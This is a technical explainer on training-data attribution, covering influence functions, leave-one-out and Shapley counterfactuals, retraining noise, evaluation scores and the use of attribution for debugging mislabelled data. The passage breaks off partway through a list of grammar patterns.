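# Which "What If" Should Training-Data Attribution Answer? Counterfactuals for Debugging, Unlearning, Compensation and Safety

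## What does it mean to say that training data caused a model's behaviour?

Training-data attribution tries to work out how particular training data affected a model's behaviour. A developer uses it to find the mislabelled photographs behind a classifier's mistakes. People who want their text deleted from a language model, illustrators who want a share of an image generator's income, and auditors looking for the source of a harmful behaviour also need some version of it. The mathematics goes back to influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s and describe how much an estimate changes when one observation gets slightly more or less weight. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the surge of methods that followed.

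All of this work is about how a model would differ if its training data had been different. A counterfactual is a stated alternative to what happened, in this case a model trained on other data. The data could differ in many ways, and the answer depends on which one is chosen.

### From data to a model, and back

A training set is a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters; large language models have billions. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, such as how low a probability it gave the actual next word. The training algorithm usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in small batches, in shuffled order. After each batch, it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and shifts the parameters a little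 in the direction that lowers the loss. The finished parameters contain no record of how each example changed them.

The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". His 1973 theory, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), holds that an event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. Statisticians express the same idea with potential outcomes. If Y(1) is the outcome with a treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever observes both. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies this definition to model training, where the treatment is a stage of training that either took place or did not.

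Unlike a patient, who cannot live the same year twice, a model can be trained again, so the missing outcome is available in principle. But obtaining it can take a lot of computation. The evaluation in *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a training set of only 1,024. It repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out chance, which required 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. Even one run may take months for a large language model, as *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) notes when explaining why its own approach is poorly suited to pretraining.

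Repeating the training matters because the same data can yield different models, depending on the initial parameters and the order of the examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the distribution of models that training could produce with an example to the distribution it could produce without it. Lewis had similarly amended his account for causes that work by chance, requiring only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Most work compares the averages of the two distributions, which can hide other differences between them. In a small regression problem that Mlodozeniec and colleagues built, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary widely between runs, an effect that a ranking by averages would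 miss.

### Four choices behind every causal claim

"These data caused that behaviour" is an incomplete sentence until someone fixes four things.

A counterfactual about training data has to specify, among other things, what changes. The change could be removing one example or a whole group, slightly reducing an example's weight, or correcting the label on a photograph. Correcting a label differs from deleting the example because the model still learns from the relabelled photograph.

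A causal claim also depends on what the changed version is compared with. When an example is deleted, the experimenter has to decide whether to fill the gap it leaves. In the *LoRIF* experiment, the affected batch shrank from 8 examples to 7 and every other batch stayed the same. Filling the gap with a fresh example would have been a different comparison. The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the training data. A photograph of a rare bird may affect a model a lot if it is one of a hundred pictures, but not at all if it is one of a million. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) makes the general point that the value of a datum depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training data.

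A third choice is how to obtain the alternative model. The most literal method is to retrain from scratch. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes generated images to groups such as an artistic style, defines attribution this way, by comparing a model trained with the group to one trained without it. It does not claim to give a deeper causal account of any one image. Methods that need less compute train the finished model for a few more steps or replace training with a formula. Some learners' own behaviour determines which data they receive next. For these learners, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one occurrence also changes the later data, so an analyst must account for those changes and cannot simply hold the recorded log fixed.

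The last choice is which number to measure for each model. It could be the loss on one output, the probability of one answer, or how often the model shows a given behaviour across a thousand prompts.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter when nothing has to be approximated. They used a linear classifier for small pictures of clothing, a problem that has a single best solution and is simple enough to solve exactly. (They count three choices, treating the comparison as part of the other three.) For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training examples by influence, changed one choice and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

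Measuring the model's raw score for a class instead of the loss lowered agreement to 0.408. Rankings from removing an example and from raising its weight agreed at 0.980 when the increase was tiny and at 0.771 when it was larger. Changing how the alternative model arises had the largest effect, with one gradient step on the example and full re-optimisation after a minute change of weight agreeing at only 0.043. Taking five steps instead of one made little difference, leaving agreement at 0.957. In a small neural network trained on photographs, removal and extra weight gave almost unrelated rankings (−0.052 and 0.060). Such a network has no single best solution, so the optimiser may account for part of that gap, and the clothing result is cleaner evidence. Two analysts using different definitions can both compute their quantity correctly and still name different examples as the most important.

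### The main counterfactuals in formulas

Let D be the whole training set, made up of N examples or sources. Write V(S) for the measurement taken on a model trained only on the subset S, averaged over repeated runs. When the measurement is a score of the model's worth, V is a value function in the plain sense: a rule that says how much a model trained on any given subset of the sources is worth. (Deng and colleagues call such a rule a utility function and keep "value function" for the rule that gives each example its own score.)

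The leave-one-out effect of a source i is the change when i alone goes:

leave-one-out(i) = V(D) − V(D without i)

The group effect of a set G is the change when all its members go together:

group(G) = V(D) − V(D without G)

The first formula is a special case of the second. *STRIDE* (2026) therefore treats attribution as a single function of the removed set, and the leave-one-out effect as the case where that set has one member.

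Infinitesimal reweighting keeps the example and turns a dial. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

(1/N) × (sum of the losses on all N examples) + ε × (loss on example i)

and let m(θ) be the measurement on a model with parameters θ. The quantity of interest is the slope of m(θ(ε)) at ε = 0, where the dial stands at the ordinary model. Each example already has weight 1/N, so turning the dial to ε = −1/N cancels example i entirely. Multiplying the slope by 1/N therefore gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Influence functions compute this slope from gradients and curvature. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, describe real removal as a finite step along the same path, and the estimate is good only as far as that path is nearly straight.

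The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the sources joining the training set one at a time, and note how much value i adds on arrival:

Shapley(i) = the average, over all orders of joining, of V(earlier arrivals plus i) − V(earlier arrivals)

An equivalent way to compute the Shapley value is to average what i adds to the subsets of each size that lack i, and then average over the sizes. Deng and colleagues use this form to show how closely the Shapley value is related to the leave-one-out effect. Both are weighted averages of the same added values, but the leave-one-out effect puts all its weight on the largest subset, which contains everything except i. The argument that the Shapley weighting is fair rests on a set of axioms and belongs in the discussion of payment.

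### One example with two near-copies

In an example with three sources, A and B are near-copies and C is distinct. A or B alone gives a value of 6, both together also give 6, and C always adds 3.

| Sources in the training set | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 9 |
| A, B and C | 9 |

The leave-one-out effect of A is V(A, B, C) − V(B, C) = 9 − 9 = 0. For B it is 9 − V(A, C) = 0, and for C it is 9 − V(A, B) = 9 − 6 = 3. The group effect of A and B is 9 − V(C) = 9 − 3 = 6. For the Shapley value of A there are six orders to go through:

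| Order of joining | Value before A joins | Value after A joins | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The last column sums to 18, so A's average over the six orders is 18 / 6 = 3. Averaging by subset size also gives 3. A adds 6 to the empty set, 0 to B, 6 to C, and 0 to B and C together, so its averages for subsets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 6, 3 and 0, and their mean is 3. B has the same value by symmetry, and C adds 3 in every order, so all three Shapley values are 3.

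The values in the first table don't determine the result of infinitesimal reweighting, because none of them are for A at partial weight. If A and B together are far more than enough to teach the behaviour, slightly reducing A's weight changes nothing and the slope is zero. If the value still rises slightly with their combined weight, A and B get the same small slope.

Neither A nor B made a difference by Lewis's simple test, yet removing both loses two thirds of the value. Philosophers distinguish two cases like this. In preemption, one would-be assassin holds fire on seeing the other shoot. In symmetrical overdetermination, two shots hit at once, and Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about which shooter is the cause. Training data can look like either. If A came early and B late, A may seem to have done the teaching and B to be redundant. Guu and colleagues note that the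 ideal form of TracIn, a well-known method, credits whichever example appeared first. That credit is partly luck, because shuffling decides the order. It seems better to say which alternative is meant than to look for the real cause.

Which alternative is useful depends on what A and B are. If they are two copies of a labelling error and the value is the rate of some mistake, a developer who repairs one copy sees no improvement and has to repair both. If A is a text whose author has asked for its deletion and B is a copy on somebody else's page, a model retrained without A behaves as before. That is the right outcome for a request covering only A, but it will disappoint an author who wanted the content gone. If A and B are creators, paying by leave-one-out effect gives them nothing and gives C 3, so 6 of the 9 goes to nobody, while the Shapley value pays A, B and C 3 each. If A and B are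 harmful documents and the value is the amount of harmful behaviour, an auditor who removes one document at a time finds no effect from either and misses that together they are responsible for 6 of the 9.

### Why scores that add up cannot show redundancy

Training examples are redundant when each can supply what the others supply, so that removing one changes little. Exact copies are the simplest case. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) uses the example of a support vector machine, a classic type of classifier, and a data point with an identical twin. *Dealer* (2020), a design for a data marketplace, concludes that leave-one-out valuation gives such a point zero value, however important it is. Partial overlap works the same way. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leave-one-out removal takes away only what is unique to an example, since whatever it shares with other examples remains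 in them.

Many attribution methods give each example one number and take the effect of a group to be the sum of its members' numbers. This is impossible for A, B and C. Removing A alone has no effect, so its number must be 0, and the same is true of B. Their sum is 0, but removing both has an effect of 6. Starting from an empty training set leads to the opposite error. A and B each add 6 on their own, so their numbers sum to 12, but together they add only 6. Heo and colleagues describe both errors in real attribution scores, where sums understate the effect of removing near-duplicates and overstate the benefit of adding them.

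Shapley values have the same problem. They divide a total among A, B and C rather than predict the effect of removing them. Used as predictions, the values 3, 3 and 3 correctly give an effect of 6 for removing A and B together. But they give 3 for removing A alone, when the actual effect is 0, and 6 for removing A and C, when the actual effect is 3.

Additive scores persist partly because they follow from the approximation. A linear estimate has no term in which two examples appear together, so a group's score is always the sum of its members' scores. Heo and colleagues stress that the effects of actual retraining need not add up this way. Additive scores are also convenient because, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) observes, the most influential set of 50 examples is then the 50 with the highest scores. However, those examples may all contain the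 same information.

An essential fact can also be missing from the top of the list because many examples contain it. Guu and colleagues explain that influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples, so 100 examples of a common and essential fact could each rank below one example of something less important but unique. They also give a case that no additive score can reproduce, in which two training examples each halve the loss on a test item. The loss starts at 100, so whichever example comes first lowers it by 50 and the other lowers it by 25.

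This also happens with real data. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applied a method for detecting interactions to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found highly similar training images that were redundant with one another. It also found synergy, in which images from different classes have a joint effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. Synergy can make leave-one-out effects add up to more than the joint effect, rather than less as redundancy does. If two sources are worth 6 together and nothing apart, each has a leave-one-out effect of 6, and the two effects sum to 12.

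One fix is to score pairs as well as single examples. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair to the usual sum. On all six combinations of dataset and model they tried, their estimates tracked the results of retraining without whole groups more closely than the plain sum did. In the example, a pair score of 6 for A and B would solve the problem. But if there were a third copy, removing any two of the three would have no effect, so every pair score among the copies would be zero, and only removing all three would reveal the 6. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same difficulty with the internal components of neural networks, where removing one part at a time systematically misses redundant causes, and suggests that researchers may have to search over sets of parts. Because N training examples have 2^N subsets, that search would be very hard for training data unless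 something indicated in advance which examples belong together.

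## What do the common attribution methods estimate, and what do their tests check?

Retraining a large model once for every example takes too much compute, so most methods use gradients to estimate the effect of a change to the training data. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which a developer can compute from the finished model and the training data.

### The influence function, term by term

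For a training example i and a test item, the prediction is

rise in test loss without i ≈ (1/N) × g(test) · H⁻¹ g(i)

The vector g(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i at the finished parameters. Training on i moves the parameters against this gradient, so without i they would settle slightly further along it. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is sharp, moving the parameters steeply raises the loss on the rest of the data, so multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement in those directions and enlarges it where the loss is flat. The gradient g(test) converts the movement into a change in the test loss, and 1/N is the weight that i had in training. A negative result means that removing i would lower the test loss, so i was harmful.

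Suppose a model has two parameters, with g(i) = (2, 2) and g(test) = (3, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Then H⁻¹ g(i) = (2/10, 2/0.5) = (0.2, 4), and its product with the test gradient is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 4 = 4.6. With 1,000 training examples, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0046. Multiplying the two gradients without the curvature would give 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Three quarters of that would come from the first parameter, even though it would barely move, because moving it would sharply raise the loss on the other data.

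For a real network, H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which makes it too large to store or invert. EK-FAC, a widely used method, approximates the curvature one layer at a time. TRAK and LoGRA first compress the gradients with random projections. Curvature in a neural network can also be zero or negative, which makes the inverse meaningless or unstable, so developers add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This constant can be too small to offset the negative curvature. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports an image classifier whose most negative curvature was about −5, when the usual constant was around 0.0001.

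### Why the estimates disagreed with retraining

The standard derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single best solution and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies both conditions, and the formula predicts retraining well in that case. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and by the early 2020s several groups had found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly for them. Some called the method fragile.

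Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts. Three of them are differences in the question:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished ones.
- Damping adds a penalty for moving far, which ordinary retraining doesn't have.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further optimisation then changes the model even if nobody removes anything.

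The other two are calculation errors, which come from treating a curved path as straight and from inverting H only approximately. In every neural network tested, including a small language model, the differences in the question outweighed these errors.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate. Their proximal response starts from the finished model and minimises

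(average mismatch with the finished model's own predictions on the training data) − (1/N) × (loss on example i) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the finished parameters)

where λ is the damping constant. The subtracted term pushes the model to get worse at example i, and the other two hold everything else near where it was. They deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of recomputed model. These are the Pearson correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship:

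| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement in the last column is impressive, but it is partly due to how the proximal response is defined. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that its objective is unusual and tailored to resemble influence functions. The agreement shows that the approximations are sound, but not that the quantity they estimate is useful. Bae and colleagues respond that it can still pick out influential or mislabelled examples.

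A year later Schioppa and colleagues found another limit, which is that influence scores become less predictive as training continues. They took a partly trained model, slightly reduced the weight of one training example and continued training. They repeated this for 32 training examples, using the same batches in the same order each time, and tracked the loss on 16 test items at each step. For BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation then dropped quickly and stayed near zero. For an image classifier, the correlation was never as high, and it also declined.

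They explain that the altered and original runs drift apart exponentially as training continues, so a linear estimate made at the start becomes inaccurate. They concluded that influence functions should not be judged by retraining from scratch, but that the scores are useful for correcting a model with brief fine-tuning. Relabelling the 50 most influential examples and fine-tuning for at most 50 steps fixed far more of BERT's errors than relabelling random examples did, but on images it raised the success rate by only 2%.

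Influence functions now appear to have more to do with retraining than these two papers together suggested. Work from 2025 and 2026 traces part of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining to noise in the retrained models, and shows that slopes computed through the whole of training can do much better than slopes computed at its end.

### Access decides which question an investigator can ask

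Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A developer who has the training algorithm can retrain on other data and ask how much an example contributed to the model. An investigator who has only the checkpoints saved during training can trace an example's effect along the path that training took. TracIn does this by adding up products of gradients at successive checkpoints, although Schioppa and colleagues showed that its sum leaves out how a change at one step alters later steps. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the final parameters and sometimes the training data.

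This last investigator cannot go back and find out what an example contributed, but can still ask how sensitive the model is to it now. Wei and colleagues propose to measure this by further training:

sensitivity(i) = average over random seeds of [m(finished model, trained further without i) − m(finished model, trained further on all the data)]

Here m is the measurement. The subtraction matters because most models would keep changing if training resumed, regardless of the data. If m is a loss, a positive result means leaving i out made the model worse.

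An example's contribution to a model can differ from the model's sensitivity to it. If the model has learned the example perfectly, the example's gradient is almost zero, so leaving it out of a short further training run changes very little, even though the model may have learned something important from it early on.

Wei and colleagues compared the estimates of eight gradient-based methods with the effects of further training, averaged over 100 random seeds. Plain products of gradients matched those effects closely at first, then steadily less well as training continued. The better influence-function methods held steady or improved, but never matched as closely as the gradient products had at their best. These patterns were clearest on small tabular datasets. On photographs and sentences, every method agreed much less with further training, and Wei and colleagues say the results leave something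 to be desired. An outsider who runs influence functions on a downloaded language model therefore gets a rough estimate of the model's present sensitivity to training examples, and even weaker evidence about what made the model the way it is.

### Training randomness

Deleting one example from a large dataset usually shifts a model's average behaviour by much less than a new random seed can shift a single model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this explains many of the reported failures, and that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". If an experimenter retrains only once per deletion, even a perfect prediction of the average effect will correlate poorly with the results.

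Distributional attribution trains several models on the full data, adds to each one the shift that an influence function predicts for a deletion, and compares the shifted set with the original. The comparison can use the average of a measurement, its variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. In a test on handwritten digits, the method identified examples whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement while hardly changing its average, and retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer who wants repeatable training results would look for such examples.

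Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions without assuming a single best solution. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every update of a training run. They prove that, as training continues with shrinking steps, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a small regression task, the two correlated at about 0.9 late in training. The theorem assumes that the sensitivities stay bounded during training, so it does not contradict the exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured, which violates that assumption. Only experiments can show which description fits a given model.

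The 2,550 training runs in *LoRIF* are one such experiment. The paper compares LoRIF, a compressed influence-function method, with LoGRA on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 487 test passages, it ranks the deleted sequences by their measured effect and by their influence scores, both averaged over the 50 seeds. The mean Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

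That is well above chance, so influence functions do carry information about leave-one-out retraining once averaging removes enough of the noise. The figure is still far from 1, though the methods may be somewhat better than it suggests, because fifty seeds may leave some noise in the measured effects. But the training set was tiny, and deleting one sequence from a real corpus would have a much smaller effect that is harder to detect.

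In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the noise by asking about one particular model. They fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that each training set produces exactly one model. They give each example a weight of 1, then work backwards through every training step to compute the exact slope of the measurement with respect to every weight at once. To predict the measurement after a deletion, they subtract the slopes of the deleted examples from the original measurement.

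*MAGIC* tested its predictions by removing random sets of 1% of an image classifier's training data. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods it tested. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to those methods, because they estimate the average over many training runs but were tested on a single run. But *MAGIC* also predicts the size of the change accurately, not only the ranking. Its accuracy declines as the deleted share grows to 20%, because the slope it uses describes only small changes well.

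Schioppa and colleagues also held the order of the data fixed, but their predictions still became less accurate. *MAGIC*, by contrast, follows the whole training run and requires a smooth training procedure, meaning one whose slopes change gradually as the weights change. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred ordinary steps as the starting point, but then the method can't account for data used in those steps. The method also requires access to the training algorithm and, for each output it explains, three to five times as much compute as training the model.

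The question is also limited to one particular model. A developer who wants to know why that model misbehaves can use the answer directly, but one who plans to delete data and train a new model with a new seed needs the average effect across seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest obtaining it by repeating the calculation for several seeds.

### How the linear datamodeling score works

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. An experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, trains models on each subset and averages the measurement over seeds. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' attribution scores. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between these predictions and the averaged measurements.

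Suppose there are four training examples with attribution scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the measurement is the probability of a correct answer:

| Examples kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Measured after retraining | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. With four subsets, the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

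A real test is much larger. *LoRIF* trained 500 copies of GPT-2 small, five on each of 100 random halves of a text collection. Its method scored 0.343, compared with 0.394 for EK-FAC and 0.058 for a plain product of gradients. EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer one batch of queries, while *LoRIF*'s method took less than five minutes.

These numbers are lower than they should be, because averaging five models leaves some noise in the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for the ordinary Pearson correlation:

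expected score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ here is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, not the damping constant. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.39 for GPT-2 on a text collection. With five models per subset, a perfect method would score 1/√(1 + 3.43/5) = 0.77 on the photographs and 0.96 on the text, so the same published score can mean quite different accuracy on two datasets.

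Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset, then use the differences between those models to estimate the noise and correct for it. This let them reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Two other errors come from randomness in the attribution method and from testing too few subsets. On CIFAR-10, correcting the second error made the score from 32 subsets as accurate as the score from 96.

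### What a good score supports

Even a noise-free score of 1 shows only that summed attribution scores correctly rank the average results of training on random subsets of the tested size. Multiplying every attribution score by 10 leaves the test result unchanged, so the test can't show whether a deletion would halve a behaviour or barely reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them beside the real losses, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the test covers only average effects, and they propose versions that also check changes in spread.

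Tests on random halves are also a poor guide to single deletions when examples are redundant. As with A and B in the earlier example, a method could do very well on these tests and still be wrong about the effect of deleting each near-duplicate on its own.

Deleting the examples that a method ranks highest is a more direct test for anyone who plans to act on the ranking. The *LoRIF* evaluation did this for ten test passages, using a training set of about 233,000 sequences. It measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. Removing the top-ranked 1% raised perplexity by 2.87 on average, and removing the bottom-ranked 1% lowered it by 0.68. Both runs used the same amount of data and the same number of training steps, so the difference must come from which examples were removed. With only ten passages, the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but their direction is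 clear.

All of these tests take too much compute to run on the largest models. For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, *LoRIF* instead used the tail-patch score, which is the increase in the output's probability after one extra training step on the top-ranked examples. This is a very short form of further training, so it measures sensitivity. On GPT-2 small, the gradient-based methods that did well on one test also did well on the other. Any conclusion about contribution in a 70-billion-parameter model therefore depends on a pattern found in a model hundreds of times smaller.

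*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether attribution methods for language models are useful for choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the passages that contain them. The toxicity test mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, and a method has to rank the unsafe ones highest. The fact-tracing test uses some paraphrased text so that a method cannot succeed just by matching words.

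No method performed best on every task. On some tasks, simple tools that do no attribution, including classifiers built from language models, matched or beat the attribution methods. Results also depended on the details of the test. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of toxic requests to the data, the attribution methods became substantially worse at telling unsafe examples from these refusals, which look much like them.

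The three jobs also provide different kinds of evidence. For data selection, Jiao and colleagues train a model on the chosen examples, for 200 steps in the pretraining version, so a good result shows that the selected group improves a model. The toxicity test checks rankings against labels marking which examples are unsafe. A classifier can predict those labels without using the trained model, so someone who only wants a cleaner dataset can use one and avoid the extra computation. A high filtering score is weak evidence that a method has found which of the unsafe examples made a model toxic. Testing that would require retraining without those examples.

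## What should a developer ask when debugging a model?

Suppose a hate-speech filter flags a harmless post about wages. Its developer may want to know which training posts led to the mistake, how to change the training data so that the mistake goes away, or which posts to add next. Each question compares the model with a different alternative:

| Question | Alternative model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
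| Which data produced this error? | Trained without the suspect data | Effect of removal |
| Which change to the data would remove it? | Trained with corrected labels or replacement data | Effect of relabelling or replacement |
| Which data would help next? | The current model, trained further on the new data | Value of added data at the current checkpoint |

The wages post comes from an experiment by Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*. They deliberately gave wrong labels to 1,000 of 9,632 training posts, then looked for the labels behind particular mistakes. For the wages post, their method picked out a single training post, which consisted of the word "Worker" and was wrongly labeled "hate".

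### Correcting a label can do more than deleting the example

In logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, each training example pulls on the model in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. Suppose a harmless post is wrongly labelled 1, for hate, and the model gives it a hate probability of 0.6. The post pulls towards "hate" with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and deleting it removes that pull. Correcting the label to 0 also adds a pull of 0.6 in the other direction, for a total change of 1. To a first approximation, correction has 2.5 times the effect of deletion. If the model had fitted the wrong label with a probability of 0.9, correction would have ten times the effect. Ranking examples by removal effect can therefore rank a mislabelled example low even though correcting it would help a lot.

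Yang and colleagues look for a set of training labels that, if changed, would flip one prediction. They use an influence function to estimate how relabelling each example would shift the prediction, then add up the shifts, largest first, until the total would flip it. In many cases, changing fewer than 2% of the labels was enough.

But the method doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and changing correct labels can also flip a prediction. In a test on loan data, the researchers gave applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy X applicants as defaulters. When the resulting model misclassified an X applicant, on average 60% of the examples in the flipping set came from the corrupted group. For Y applicants the figure was 23%. A person reading the X sets would soon notice the pattern, but a program that changed every label in them would also change many that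 hadn't been corrupted.

A rough ranking is good enough when a person will inspect the candidates, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to read it. Before relying on a repair, a developer should test it by retraining. When Yang and colleagues retrained with the suggested labels, the prediction flipped as expected in 87% of cases for hate speech but only about half of cases for essay grading. They used logistic regression, for which influence functions work comparatively well, so a developer repairing a neural network has even more reason to check. The test should also cover other inputs, since a change that corrects one prediction may spoil others. If training is random, the developer should repeat the test with several seeds.

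### The smallest set that flips a prediction

A developer can also look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. If the set is small, the prediction depends on little evidence, and the developer can read all of it. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) describe a classifier that mistook a positive film review mentioning sex and drugs for a negative one. Their method found that removing one training example, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the prediction. That training review was correctly labeled. The result suggests that the classifier relies too much on a film's subject, and deleting the review would be a poor way to fix that.

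The simpler search adds up the estimated effects of removing individual examples until the total should be enough to flip the model's prediction. A more careful version approximates the model without the chosen examples, re-estimates their effects and looks for a smaller set among them. This reduced the average set from 484 to 135 examples for one essay classifier and from 247 to 151 for one film-review classifier. Retraining confirmed every predicted flip for that film-review classifier, but only about three quarters for a tweet-sentiment classifier.

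The top single-example scores can miss the smallest set because removing one example changes the effect of removing another. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, analyse this exactly for a group of simple estimates that includes the slope of a fitted line. For a line through the origin, the rule is

fall in slope = (sum of x × residual over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points)

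where a residual is the distance of a point above the original line. Take four points: A at (1, 9), B and C both at (4, 9), and D at (3, 1). The slope is 84/42 = 2. Suppose a decision changes if the slope drops below 1.5.

| Points removed | New slope | Fall in slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75/41 = 1.83 | 0.17 |
| B (or C) | 48/26 = 1.85 | 0.15 |
| A and B (or A and C) | 39/25 = 1.56 | 0.44 |
| B and C | 12/10 = 1.20 | 0.80 |

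Removing A has the largest effect of any single removal. Removing A and then the next most influential point reaches 1.56, and it takes a third removal to change the decision. Removing only B and C is enough to change the decision. They are duplicates, so the slope can't move far while either remains.

Even at a microsecond per set, checking every set of 10 from 100 points would take about 200 days. Konrad and Kuschnig instead start with a guess at the largest possible fall in the slope, give each point the score (x × residual) + guess × x², and select the highest-scoring points. The fall from removing those points becomes the next guess. In the example, with a first guess of 0, A scores 7 and the duplicates, B and C, score 4 each, so the method selects A and one duplicate. Removing them lowers the slope by 0.44. With that as the next guess, A scores 7.44 and the duplicates score 11.04 each,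 so the method switches to B and C. Another round selects the same pair, so the search ends.

The method finds the strongest set of a given size, so a developer who wants the smallest set that flips a decision would increase the size until the decision changed. In simulations small enough to check every set, the method always found the strongest one. When it was applied to seven microcredit trials, removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven.

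Neural networks have no such simple formula, so searches for their flipping sets remain approximate. Several different sets may also flip the same prediction, so finding one doesn't identify a unique cause. Konrad and Kuschnig treat an influential set as something to investigate, since it may contain errors or reflect a real pattern in a small group.

### How often do influence scores find the right data?

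In the mislabelling experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them. Language models usually offer no such answer key. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, made one by training models with and without particular data. They chose four patterns of English grammar:

- After "there are", English allows "few cars" but not "all cars".
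- Words such as "anymore" usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore".
- A question can begin "Which girls ran" but not "Which ran girls".
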